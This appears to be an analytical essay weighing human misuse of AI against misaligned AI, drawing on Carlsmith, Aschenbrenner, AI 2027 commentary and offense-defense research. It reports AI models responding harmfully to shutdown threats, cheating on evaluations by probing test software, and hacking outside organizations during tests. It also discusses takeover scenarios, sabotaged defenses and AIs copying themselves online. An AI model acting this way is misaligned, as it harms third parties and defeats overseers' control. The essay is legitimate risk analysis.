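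| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 25% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% |
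| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six | About 5% | About 0.5% |

With Carlsmith's figure for the first step, Aschenbrenner's total would be about 1.3%. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10% in 2022.

Aschenbrenner accepted the 65% chance of enormous damage. He found harm on the scale of climate change quite plausible, and remarked that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI. But he doubted that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control. Like the argument about human misusers, his reply is therefore more reassuring about who ends up in charge than about any single disaster.

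### Why competition might be enough

Aschenbrenner saw human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. His main example was China, which he described as a very misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He worried about China but thought other countries had so far contained it. He also gave the example of Amazon, which doesn't share humanity's overall goals but is kept more or less useful by laws and markets. He expected a misaligned AI to face similar opposition, including from less general AI systems built for jobs such as cyber defense.

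He also thought defenders could physically stop it. An AI system needs compute, so a government could intercept shipments of chips or bomb the data centers. And he expected people to be cautious, as they were during the COVID-19 pandemic. Regulators suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, though such trials could have brought vaccines months earlier.

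Aschenbrenner concluded that doom requires one of two special conditions. One is a sudden jump in capability, often called "foom," that leaves everyone else far behind. He agreed that humanity would be doomed if somebody in a garage could suddenly build such a system in today's world. The other is long-run correlated deception, in which many AI systems are misaligned in a similar way, hide it through testing and years of use, and work together until they control enough of the world to take the rest. He found this hard to believe because rival militaries would have to hand control to the same or very similar systems, and the US military would have every reason to make sure that its AI really did fight China's.

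### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answered that power could pass to misaligned systems as a group, even if they kept competing with one another and none of them took over the world.

Carlsmith compared this with the relationship between humans and chimpanzees. No one person has taken over the world, and human institutions constantly restrain one another, but this doesn't protect chimpanzees, who have no power over what people do to their forests. He also imagined a world with several very powerful AI systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website. The systems might be evenly matched and keep one another in check, but if humans could no longer compete with any of them, the future would still be shaped by the pursuit of clicks.

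In his report, Carlsmith calls this kind of comparison suggestive but "far from airtight." Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. This second difference matters a great deal because the hope behind aligned defenders is that some powerful AI systems will work for humans, and chimpanzees never had humans working for them. The comparison still shows that rivalry among the strong doesn't by itself protect the weak, and Carlsmith's argument needs only that much at this point.

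So a world with many AI systems is reassuring only if humans stay competitive in it. Carlsmith saw two ways this could happen:

- People learn to build aligned systems that are about as capable as the misaligned ones.
- People can't do that, but have enough other advantages to keep up, such as control of compute, existing armies, simpler AI tools, or misaligned systems that they manage to get useful work from anyway.

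He thought aligned systems would be great if people could get them. He saw the other advantages as mostly a temporary fix, because the most capable systems would keep improving. He suspected that this was the main source of the disagreement.

Carlsmith thought that AI systems able to plan and understand strategy would probably beat simpler, narrow tools at tasks that bring power, though he wasn't certain and said it would be a big source of comfort to be wrong. He also pointed out that training a system takes far more compute than running it. A misaligned system might need only a small share of the world's compute to be dangerous, and it could buy, steal or trick its way into more. The people who control the chips might also not know that anything was wrong.

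He was even more skeptical about ordering one misaligned AI to fight another. By assumption, such a system will try to grab power in some circumstances, so directing it safely is nearly as hard as aligning it. Anyone who wants it to win also has a reason to give it more resources and autonomy. This seems to me the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's case, because AIs aren't much of a safeguard if the people directing them can't trust them.

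### What has to be correlated

Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different AI systems would have "some very correlated alignment failure." Carlsmith thought there was an obvious source of correlation: whether anyone has worked out how to align such systems. If nobody has, every company that builds them will build misaligned ones, even if the companies share no code or staff. Similarly, before anyone understood metal fatigue, every aircraft maker risked making the same kind of mistake.

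The same could happen if alignment were only partly solved. The methods that work might apply only to weaker systems, or might require so much extra training and so many restrictions that the resulting system can't compete. People in the field call this disadvantage an alignment tax. Developers would then know how to make a safe system but still deploy many unsafe ones.

Carlsmith also separated three things that Aschenbrenner had run together:

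- *Correlated misalignment* means that many systems have aims their developers didn't intend, because the failures share a cause.
- *Correlated deception* means that many of them also hide this.
- *Active collaboration* means that they work together against people.

Suppose three companies each build a misaligned AI. The first system's goal is to gain users for its product, the second's is to raise its score on some internal measure, and the third's is to keep running. None has information about the others' goals. This is correlated misalignment without collaboration, and it may involve little deception if the systems are so profitable that people use them despite knowing the risks. Carlsmith's worry requires neither collaboration nor much deception. He did expect plenty of deception if misalignment is widespread, because hiding bad goals helps achieve them, but he didn't expect the systems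 to coordinate it from the beginning. Whether copies of a system or rival systems would cooperate is a separate question.

Aschenbrenner thought the scenario needed AIs to collaborate, because otherwise there should be warnings. One AI might expose another, or a failed power grab might frighten governments into a moratorium. Carlsmith thought that AIs exposing one another would help if people could reward them for it. But he doubted that many AIs would be capable enough to scare the world into stopping a hugely profitable industry, yet too weak to seize power. He also didn't expect governments to correct every small power grab. An AI might copy itself onto the internet and quietly earn money there, and the world might just live with the problem.

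Carlsmith conceded that slower progress would probably bring complicated bargaining between people and moderately powerful misaligned systems, which he found somewhat comforting. I think he is right that catastrophe doesn't require correlated deception, but he hasn't shown that humans' other advantages would disappear quickly. If they last for a decade or two, the competition Aschenbrenner describes could protect people long enough to solve alignment.

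### Buterin and the scenario in which everyone else stands still

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027," a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. By 2030, an AI named Consensus-1 controls most of the world. It releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

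Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a response to the AI 2027 scenario that July. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts his essay and answers it in a series of comments. Buterin set aside whether AI would progress that fast or be misaligned. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly unchanged, even though it includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

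He then went through the ways the AI might win. He guessed that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, which he thought enough to stop any airborne disease that exists today. Against hacking, developers could use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing it. Against persuasion, people could have their own AI, slightly less intelligent than the persuader, check what they are told.

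Buterin called his arguments speculative and didn't expect humans to win cleanly, but he thought a powerful AI might not attack if the attack had a high chance of at least partly failing. This deterrence would fail if the AI controlled all local security forces, could disable every country's defenses at once, or persuaded people that defense is unnecessary. He therefore saw danger in the common plan to make one leading AI safe and help it win the race. If that AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be strong enough to resist it.

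Kokotajlo agreed with part of this. He accepted that a well-prepared rival with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack, such as the one with biological weapons. He also agreed that creating a single AI hegemon is not the only path forward, and said real events would probably be messier than the scenario.

His main reply was that the rival would no longer exist, because he expected the leading companies to have bought, merged with or crushed their competitors by 2028. The AIs of any companies that remained could easily be misaligned too. In the scenario, OpenBrain's Chinese rival has raced just as hard, so its AI is no more trustworthy. Competitive pressure is therefore another possible cause of correlated misalignment, since it could lead every developer to skip the work of making AI safe even if somebody knew how to do it.

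Kokotajlo also thought that an aligned AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger one could sabotage its defenses or find a strategy it had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the period of fastest progress, but he guessed that the alignment tax would set a careful company back by more than three months. Resisting hackers also wouldn't be enough to win. France, in his example, would also have to beat a robot army that the American and Chinese economies had built.

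The six-month figure is a judgment with no calculation behind it. Tom Davidson, another commenter, questioned it, arguing that six months matters little if building physical infrastructure and preparing a takeover take years. If he's right, a world where just one laboratory solves alignment is much safer than Kokotajlo suggests, which is a good reason not to merge all the laboratories into one project. Abram Demski, also a commenter, doubted that more companies would help, since even hundreds of them would train AI with similar methods on similar data.

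### Whether people would notice sabotaged defenses

Demski also objected that, in the scenario, all the best defensive technology comes from AI, and all the best AI is on the same side. If some invention would block a takeover, the AI systems could fail to develop it or produce a poor version. A human misuser has no such influence over the defenders' equipment.

To catch this, Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make their own list separately. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against it. He doubted that a company would put in this much effort, and wasn't sure how much the check would help.

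Kokotajlo replied by comparing a company's AI to OpenAI itself. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and they could list reforms it ought to adopt. OpenAI hasn't adopted the ones experts would rank highest, and this hasn't convinced the public that the company is malicious. Employees might be equally unable to agree on whether their AI was sabotaging them or just had different priorities. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, objected that a whole company distrusting its AI would be more like the US government and civil society jointly pressuring OpenAI, which he thought would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI while a few junior employees worried.

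Unlike a terrorist group, a misaligned AI may have leaders' trust, so the disagreement depends partly on whether they become suspicious before they have handed it too much control.

### How much correlation the contrast needs

The contrast between misuse and misalignment depends on shared causes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are five AI developers, each with a 50% chance of building misaligned systems.

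If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. There would almost always be at least one aligned AI to oppose the others, and Aschenbrenner's reply would look strong. But if all five rely on one method that either works or doesn't, the chance that they all fail is 50%.

An intermediate case is perhaps more realistic. Suppose there is a 40% chance that no available method works, in which case every developer fails. If one does work, each developer has a one-in-six chance of applying it badly. Each developer's chance of failure is still 50%, but the chance that all five fail is about 40%. The shared cause accounts for nearly all the risk that nobody has an aligned defender, even though it doesn't explain every failure.

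Correlation also makes it less likely that anybody builds a misaligned system. The chance is 50% with one shared method and 97% with independent failures. Someone who thinks a single misaligned AI would be fatal should therefore prefer the shared method, while someone who thinks the other AIs could contain it should prefer independence.

Two complications make the calculation less favorable to Aschenbrenner. A single surviving aligned AI may be too weak to protect anybody, as Kokotajlo's alignment tax implies. And if the leader absorbs or defeats its rivals before they can affect the outcome, only the leader's alignment matters, so the risk is 50% no matter how independent the failures are.

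Carlsmith counts a system as misaligned if it seeks power in unintended ways on any of the inputs it actually receives, so a misaligned system might still behave well nearly all the time and do useful defensive work. The contrast between human misuse and misaligned AI is therefore sharpest when the failures are shared across AI systems, severe and hard to notice.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

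Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how similar different developers' models are, though most of it measures errors, not aims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models on questions that both get wrong. In the most surprising case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although there was no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more correlated errors.

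*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Surprising events cause some shared error among all forecasters, so the comparison with humans is more informative than the 0.77 alone. It is rough, though, because the human range comes from earlier work.

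Buying from several companies may not fix this. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets in which two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that choosing models that produce text differently is a partial remedy. They measured this difference across 38 models by testing how well pairs of responses compress together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs of models that differed more shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten sets of test questions. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

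Shared errors weaken a defense in which one company's AI checks another's, even though getting a chemistry question wrong isn't evidence that a model seeks power. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of 37 kinds of behavior, warns that AI judges may share blind spots, especially for subtle misalignment that leading models fail to recognize. An aligned defender with those blind spots could miss such misalignment in the AI it checks.

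### Evidence that models misbehave differently

Tests of misbehavior show much larger differences between developers. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five developers in simulated office jobs, running each model through 35 scenarios 25 times each. While doing routine tasks, the model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and a chance to respond harmfully.

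The average rate of harmful behavior ranged from 0.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. When both the threat and the opportunity were removed, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs. Newer models sometimes did much better than their predecessors. The rate fell from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% to 0.2% between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

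These differences support Aschenbrenner's argument. If nobody could do anything about the cause of misalignment, one developer's model probably wouldn't misbehave hundreds of times as often as another's. But the rates depend heavily on the test. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found rates from 22% to 98% across ten model variants, with eight above 65%. The types of misbehavior also varied by model family, perhaps because developers train their models differently.

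The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack, then looked for attempts to get the answer by breaking those rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating, and concluded that training methods make a substantial difference.

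For Carlsmith's argument, it matters more that every model cheated than that their methods varied. Correlated misalignment requires only that none of the systems can be fully trusted, even if they have different bad aims or misbehave in different ways. Still, cheating on an exercise is very different from trying to disempower humanity, and a model that cheats might be willing to help stop another model that tries to do that.

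Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had hacked another company (Fortune, 2026). Two leading developers had therefore failed to keep their models within the limits of a test, partly because of the test environments and partly because of the models themselves.

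In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic found that its models repeatedly interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued the task even when this could cause harm. The severity varied among Claude models. Each case involved a single AI working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or escape oversight. These failures were serious, but they look more like recklessness than attempts to gain power.

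The assessment also makes Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.2% less reassuring. Another Claude model, Mythos 5, caused the incident that worried Anthropic most, and the company's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. One of a developer's models can evidently do almost perfectly on a test while another behaves badly in a situation nobody thought to test.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judges that AI agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report supports the idea that the problem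 is industry-wide but doesn't show how evenly it is spread.

There are theoretical reasons to expect all developers to share some of the problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that causes such as rewarding the wrong behavior are not specific to one company's training process, and recommends that a developer explain why serious misalignment in a competitor's model wouldn't also appear in its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, so models that look independent may share weaknesses.

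None of this directly tests the common cause Carlsmith had in mind, the lack of any method that keeps working as AI becomes much more capable than people. Today's developers might differ in how well they apply methods that will all fail later. The evidence on how correlation changes with capability is also mixed. The studies of errors found more similarity among better models, but AISI found no clear trend in cheating. On present evidence, I'd expect alignment failures to be partly correlated. Some of the contrast with human misuse would then remain, but it would be a weaker reason to dismiss misuse than if everyone's AI failed together.

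## The reply that equal capability does not stop an attacker

In the toy model, attackers could use their cost advantage k to defeat a defender who did everything else right. Better AI on both sides doesn't necessarily help, because it may lower the cost of attack as fast as it lowers the cost of defense. Some critics of the outmatching argument therefore think parity is the wrong thing to check, and ask instead whether some technologies favor attackers and whether AI will help people find them.

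### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. They haven't drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

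Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why and some would work it out. It could confiscate batteries and glass, but some people would hide them. Bostrom expects many cities would be destroyed.

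Having AI as capable as the bombers' would not make a city blast-proof. It might help the police find bombers before they acted, but that is different from being protected by being stronger than the attackers in a fight.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably detect and stop small groups, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

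A technology can meet this definition without being extremely easy to use. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Five people have a negligible share of the world's resources, so they would seem harmless in a comparison of total strength.

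Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis therefore doesn't refute the outmatching argument, but it shows that the argument assumes either that no technology would give small groups the means to devastate civilization, or that defenders could cope with one that did.

Preventing such attacks might require policing so thorough that hardly anyone could prepare one unseen. Aligned AI could make such surveillance affordable. The same surveillance would also give a would-be dictator the means to keep power, so defending against the first of Shlegeris's two kinds of misuse could make the second more likely.

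### Knowledge that helps both sides

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a reason to expect black balls sooner. He worries that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin," technologies that are cheap, easy to make and use, and capable of killing nearly everyone.

Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature is inherently dual-use, serving both helpful and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. He doesn't think people could have had the benefits without the danger, and he expects the same of AI that is extremely good at finding out how the world works.

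Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks such restrictions are unstable. Understanding reality is a clear goal, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share, and armies and open-source groups will draw the line in different places. Restrictions can also be cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

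None of this shows that attackers would win. The knowledge that helps one person design a virus may help another design a vaccine, so dual use is compatible with an even contest. Nielsen's argument also requires some attacks to be much simpler than any defense against them. He says only that there is "no intrinsic requirement for symmetry" and points to nuclear weapons, a good example because nobody has found a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack. But only nine states have them, largely because the materials are so hard to make, which suggests that scarcity can protect people even without a reliable defense.

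Nielsen thinks the best reply to his view is that institutions could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic sequences, and use superintelligent AI to help. He agrees that handling problems as they arise works well in the short term and has worked for thousands of past inventions. But he doubts that it would keep working if AI produced dangerous discoveries faster than institutions could adapt.

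One of his own examples, mirror bacteria, shows that restraint can work but has limits. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognize them and that they could cause a mass extinction. Several researchers who had been working toward mirror life published a warning and stopped. Nobody needed a countermeasure, because few people could do the work and they were willing to give it up. AI that let thousands of people do the work would remove that protection.

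Nielsen concludes that the amount of destructive power AI creates matters more than whether humans or AI systems control it. He thinks alignment research may even increase the danger, by making AI more attractive to customers and speeding up its development. People who expect aligned defenders to contain misuse are relying on the same research to reduce it.

### What carries over from rogue AI

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considers out-of-control AGIs rather than human misusers. He argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect the world from them because of an imbalance between offense and defense, people's lack of trust in the good AGIs, limited resources, and the need to prevent bad AGIs from existing in the first place.

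The imbalance applies fully to human misusers, because a plague is as hard to stop when a person ordered it as when an AI did. Byrnes's expectation that responsible actors would be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively also applies, since a government hunting terrorists has laws to obey and bystanders to protect.

Distrust of the government's AI is still partly a problem when the adversary is human. The AI may deserve trust, but officials who can't confirm this might keep it away from weapons and power grids. Defenders' limited resources are less reason for pessimism in this case, because human misusers usually start with far less.

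There will always be malicious people, but developers can keep dangerous models away from some of them, and police can arrest others. Byrnes thinks out-of-control AGIs may call for extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct. Milder measures have a better chance against humans, so his pessimism applies only partly to human misuse.

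### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

So far, k has been fixed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show why k may change as both sides put in more effort, even if neither gets ahead.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a defender building a wall along a border. If the wall covers only half the border, it achieves little, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the budget covers the whole border and makes the wall much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany invaded by that route. They find it plausible that doubling both countries' resources would have noticeably helped France.

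In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, growth in both armies at first helps the attacker, who can send more troops through weak points. Eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line, and further growth favors defense because attackers need a large local advantage to break through (about three to one, by a common rule of thumb). They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

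They find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, which happens with probability 1 − x. The expected number of flaws that the attacker alone holds is therefore

N · x · (1 − x)

With 100 flaws, the expected numbers are:

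| Chance x that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws both sides find | Flaws only the attacker finds | Flaws neither side finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 98 | About 1 | About 0 |

The two sides are equally capable in every row, but the attacker's haul rises from 9 to 25 before falling to about 1. A defender could therefore match attackers' capability throughout and still become less safe for years.

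The share of flaws a defender finds can also matter more than its lead over the attacker. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side searches independently. If the defender finds 50 and the attacker finds 10, the attacker still has about 5 that the defender missed, despite the defender's fivefold lead. If both find 99, the attacker has only about 1 that the defender missed.

### How far to trust the flaw-finding model

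The calculation assumes that the defender fixes every flaw immediately and that nobody introduces new ones. In practice, fixes take time and don't reach everyone. New code also brings new flaws, so a defender who found 99% of last year's may have found few of this year's. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give people more products, and more complex ones, to defend, though it may also help them design safer systems. Defenders' long-run advantage depends on finding flaws faster than developers add them.

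The calculation also assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. If they use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. At x = 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 between their discoveries would reduce the attacker's 25 flaws to 5. The similarity between different companies' models might therefore be useful in cybersecurity, though those models may not find the same software flaws.

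It's hard to say where on the curve defenders are now. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% and fixed 61% of the flaws that organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code. For every 100 flaws, an attacker who independently found them at the same rate would know about roughly 30 that the defender had not fixed. The 30 is only an illustration, because both rates have probably risen since then and planted flaws may differ from real ones.

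A single flaw could be enough for an attack to succeed. At x = 0.99, the attacker holds about one flaw on average and has about a 63% chance of holding at least one. But the same report notes that an attack usually takes several steps, each giving the defender a chance to detect it. Counting flaws exaggerates the danger if most of them are of little use to the attacker.

Defenders may also be slower than attackers to put an equally capable model to use. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds that success depends on defenders adopting AI at least as quickly as attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders find it hard to adopt AI tools in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality. Attackers don't have this constraint because they can try again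 when a tool fails, whereas a tool that fails at a power company might cause a blackout.

### Where more effort keeps helping the attacker

Defense catches up in the model because the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this works for a ship that shoots down incoming missiles. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, and the two sides fire equal numbers. With 10 missiles, one gets through on average, and with 1,000, a hundred do. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in one another's way. The attacker therefore keeps benefiting as both arsenals grow. Swarms of drones may be easier to block, because defending drones can hover in place and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain of this.

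*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes having more of an existing capability from having a new one. The effects of more drones or more flaw-finding are easier to predict. The effects of new weapons are harder to predict because they bring new tactics, which both sides learn by trial and error. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favored defense. AI will probably bring both kinds of change, so the flaw-finding curve is a poor guide to its overall effects.

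### The historical record

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks forecasts of a large shift toward offense face a heavy burden of proof, because past technological revolutions rarely produced one. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s. No country has gained a decisive advantage through hacking, and viruses haven't destroyed the internet economy, though someone in 1970 might have predicted that giving terrorists so much computing power would be a disaster. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per person varied a great deal between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend.

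Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the territory it takes, and a hacker needs good security too. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore makes every attacker more vulnerable.

One commenter objected that this might not hold when there is a great deal to defend. The commenter had built a simple simulation in which attackers and defenders search a grid for weaknesses. On a tiny grid, multiplying both budgets makes no difference, because the two sides already find everything. On an unlimited grid, it helps only the attacker, because the defender almost never checks the squares the attacker does.

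The formula above gives the same result. If software has a million flaws and each side finds 1,000 of them, the attacker finds about 999 that the defender misses. If both sides become ten times as productive, that number rises to about 9,900. The commenter warned that the simulation was unrealistic and might have bugs, but the formula supports the basic point. Past stability may be partly due to the amount of software growing along with people's ability to search it. AI could increase that ability much faster.

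In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe questions whether war deaths measure the balance at all, since strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. The territory that the most powerful states control might be a better measure, and it has grown enormously over human history. O'Keefe also points out that a temporary advantage can be enough, because it is little comfort to a conquered people that their conquerors will one day have to defend themselves. The worst wars have also become deadlier, even though the average war has not.

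O'Keefe is mainly concerned with misaligned AI, which might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. For example, it could poison the atmosphere without harming itself, because it doesn't breathe. Most human attackers lack this advantage, so Tabarrok's explanation applies better to them. It doesn't apply to the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who may not care whether they survive. Another of Tabarrok's commenters made the most important point for misuse, that the number of people a lone killer can murder in a given time has risen sharply, whatever has happened to the balance between states.

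Tabarrok's follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, argues that people overestimate the threat from new weapons because they assume defenders won't adapt. Accurate long-range rifles should have made it much easier to kill a US president, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and protective glass. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any effective countermeasure that cost less than losing carriers. The damage a weapon could do to unprepared defenders is therefore an upper bound on what it would cost defenders who can adapt.

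This argument is persuasive for presidents and aircraft carriers, which are few and valuable, and whose protectors can afford to spend a lot on each one. But in a pandemic nearly everyone is a target, and defenders may not adapt until after the first attack. An upper bound on deaths also offers little reassurance if it is a billion and a single attack could get close to it.

### Whether strength in one field makes up for weakness in another

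Buterin, whose reply to AI 2027 relied on defensive technology, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that one field where offense has the advantage isn't necessarily a disaster, because fields where defense has the advantage can compensate. Cannons made castles far less useful, but he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors offense more now than it did a thousand years ago.

One reader wondered how defenders with equally capable AI could outmatch attackers across fields as different as hacking and biology, since securing a computer doesn't cure a disease. The answer seems to depend on whether the attacker must succeed in several fields or can choose one.

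Suppose a biological attacker must steal data, order materials, do laboratory work and release the pathogen, all without the police noticing. If the attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of these four steps, the chance of completing the attack is about 41%. If better computer security cut the chance of stealing the data to 20%, the chance of completing the attack would fall to about 10%, so in this case strong cybersecurity does compensate for weaker defenses elsewhere.

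But if the attacker can choose between hacking a power grid and releasing a pathogen, a nearly perfect defense of the grid makes the pathogen more attractive. Buterin's point is therefore much stronger against someone who wants to conquer a country, which usually requires success in many fields, than against someone who wants to kill many of its people, which may require success in only one.

### Physical limits in biology

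Biology also shows why more intelligence may not be enough for a defender. An AI might design a good vaccine for a new virus within hours, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. Likewise, the air filters and tests in Buterin's plan against airborne disease help only if people have already built and installed them.

Attackers also face physical limits, because they need equipment, materials and practical skill to turn a design into a pathogen that can infect people. But an attacker may need only a small amount of a contagious pathogen, while the defender has, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a very large surface to cover.

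This suggests that defenders would do better to exploit the attacker's physical limits than to rely on having equally capable AI. The controls on equipment and genetic sequences that Nielsen describes could work even if the attacker's AI were somewhat better than the defenders', provided the attacker couldn't get the materials another way.

### Control or only destruction

An offense-dominant technology doesn't automatically give its user a decisive advantage. If anyone could level a city with a battery and some glass, nobody could rule for long, since any subject with a grievance could destroy the ruler's capital. The more widely available such a weapon is, the less it helps anyone keep control. Someone might use it for extortion, but they would have rivals with the same weapon.

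Bostrom distinguishes easy nukes from another vulnerability he calls a "safe first strike." Here, only powerful actors have the weapon, but whoever attacks first can destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. He imagines a Cold War in which both superpowers could easily track each other's nuclear submarines. Each would have had a strong incentive to attack first. A successful first strike could leave one state with no serious rivals, which is much closer to a decisive advantage. But only states and perhaps a few companies could carry one out. To gain control this way, a small group would need a weapon that nobody else had, a way to disable all its rivals, and the means to govern afterward.

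States may fare worst when offense has an intermediate advantage over defense, rather than a very strong one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. At intermediate levels of offensive advantage, deterrence requires expensive arsenals and any war is large. When the advantage is very strong, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. The model doesn't apply to attackers whose goal is mass death.

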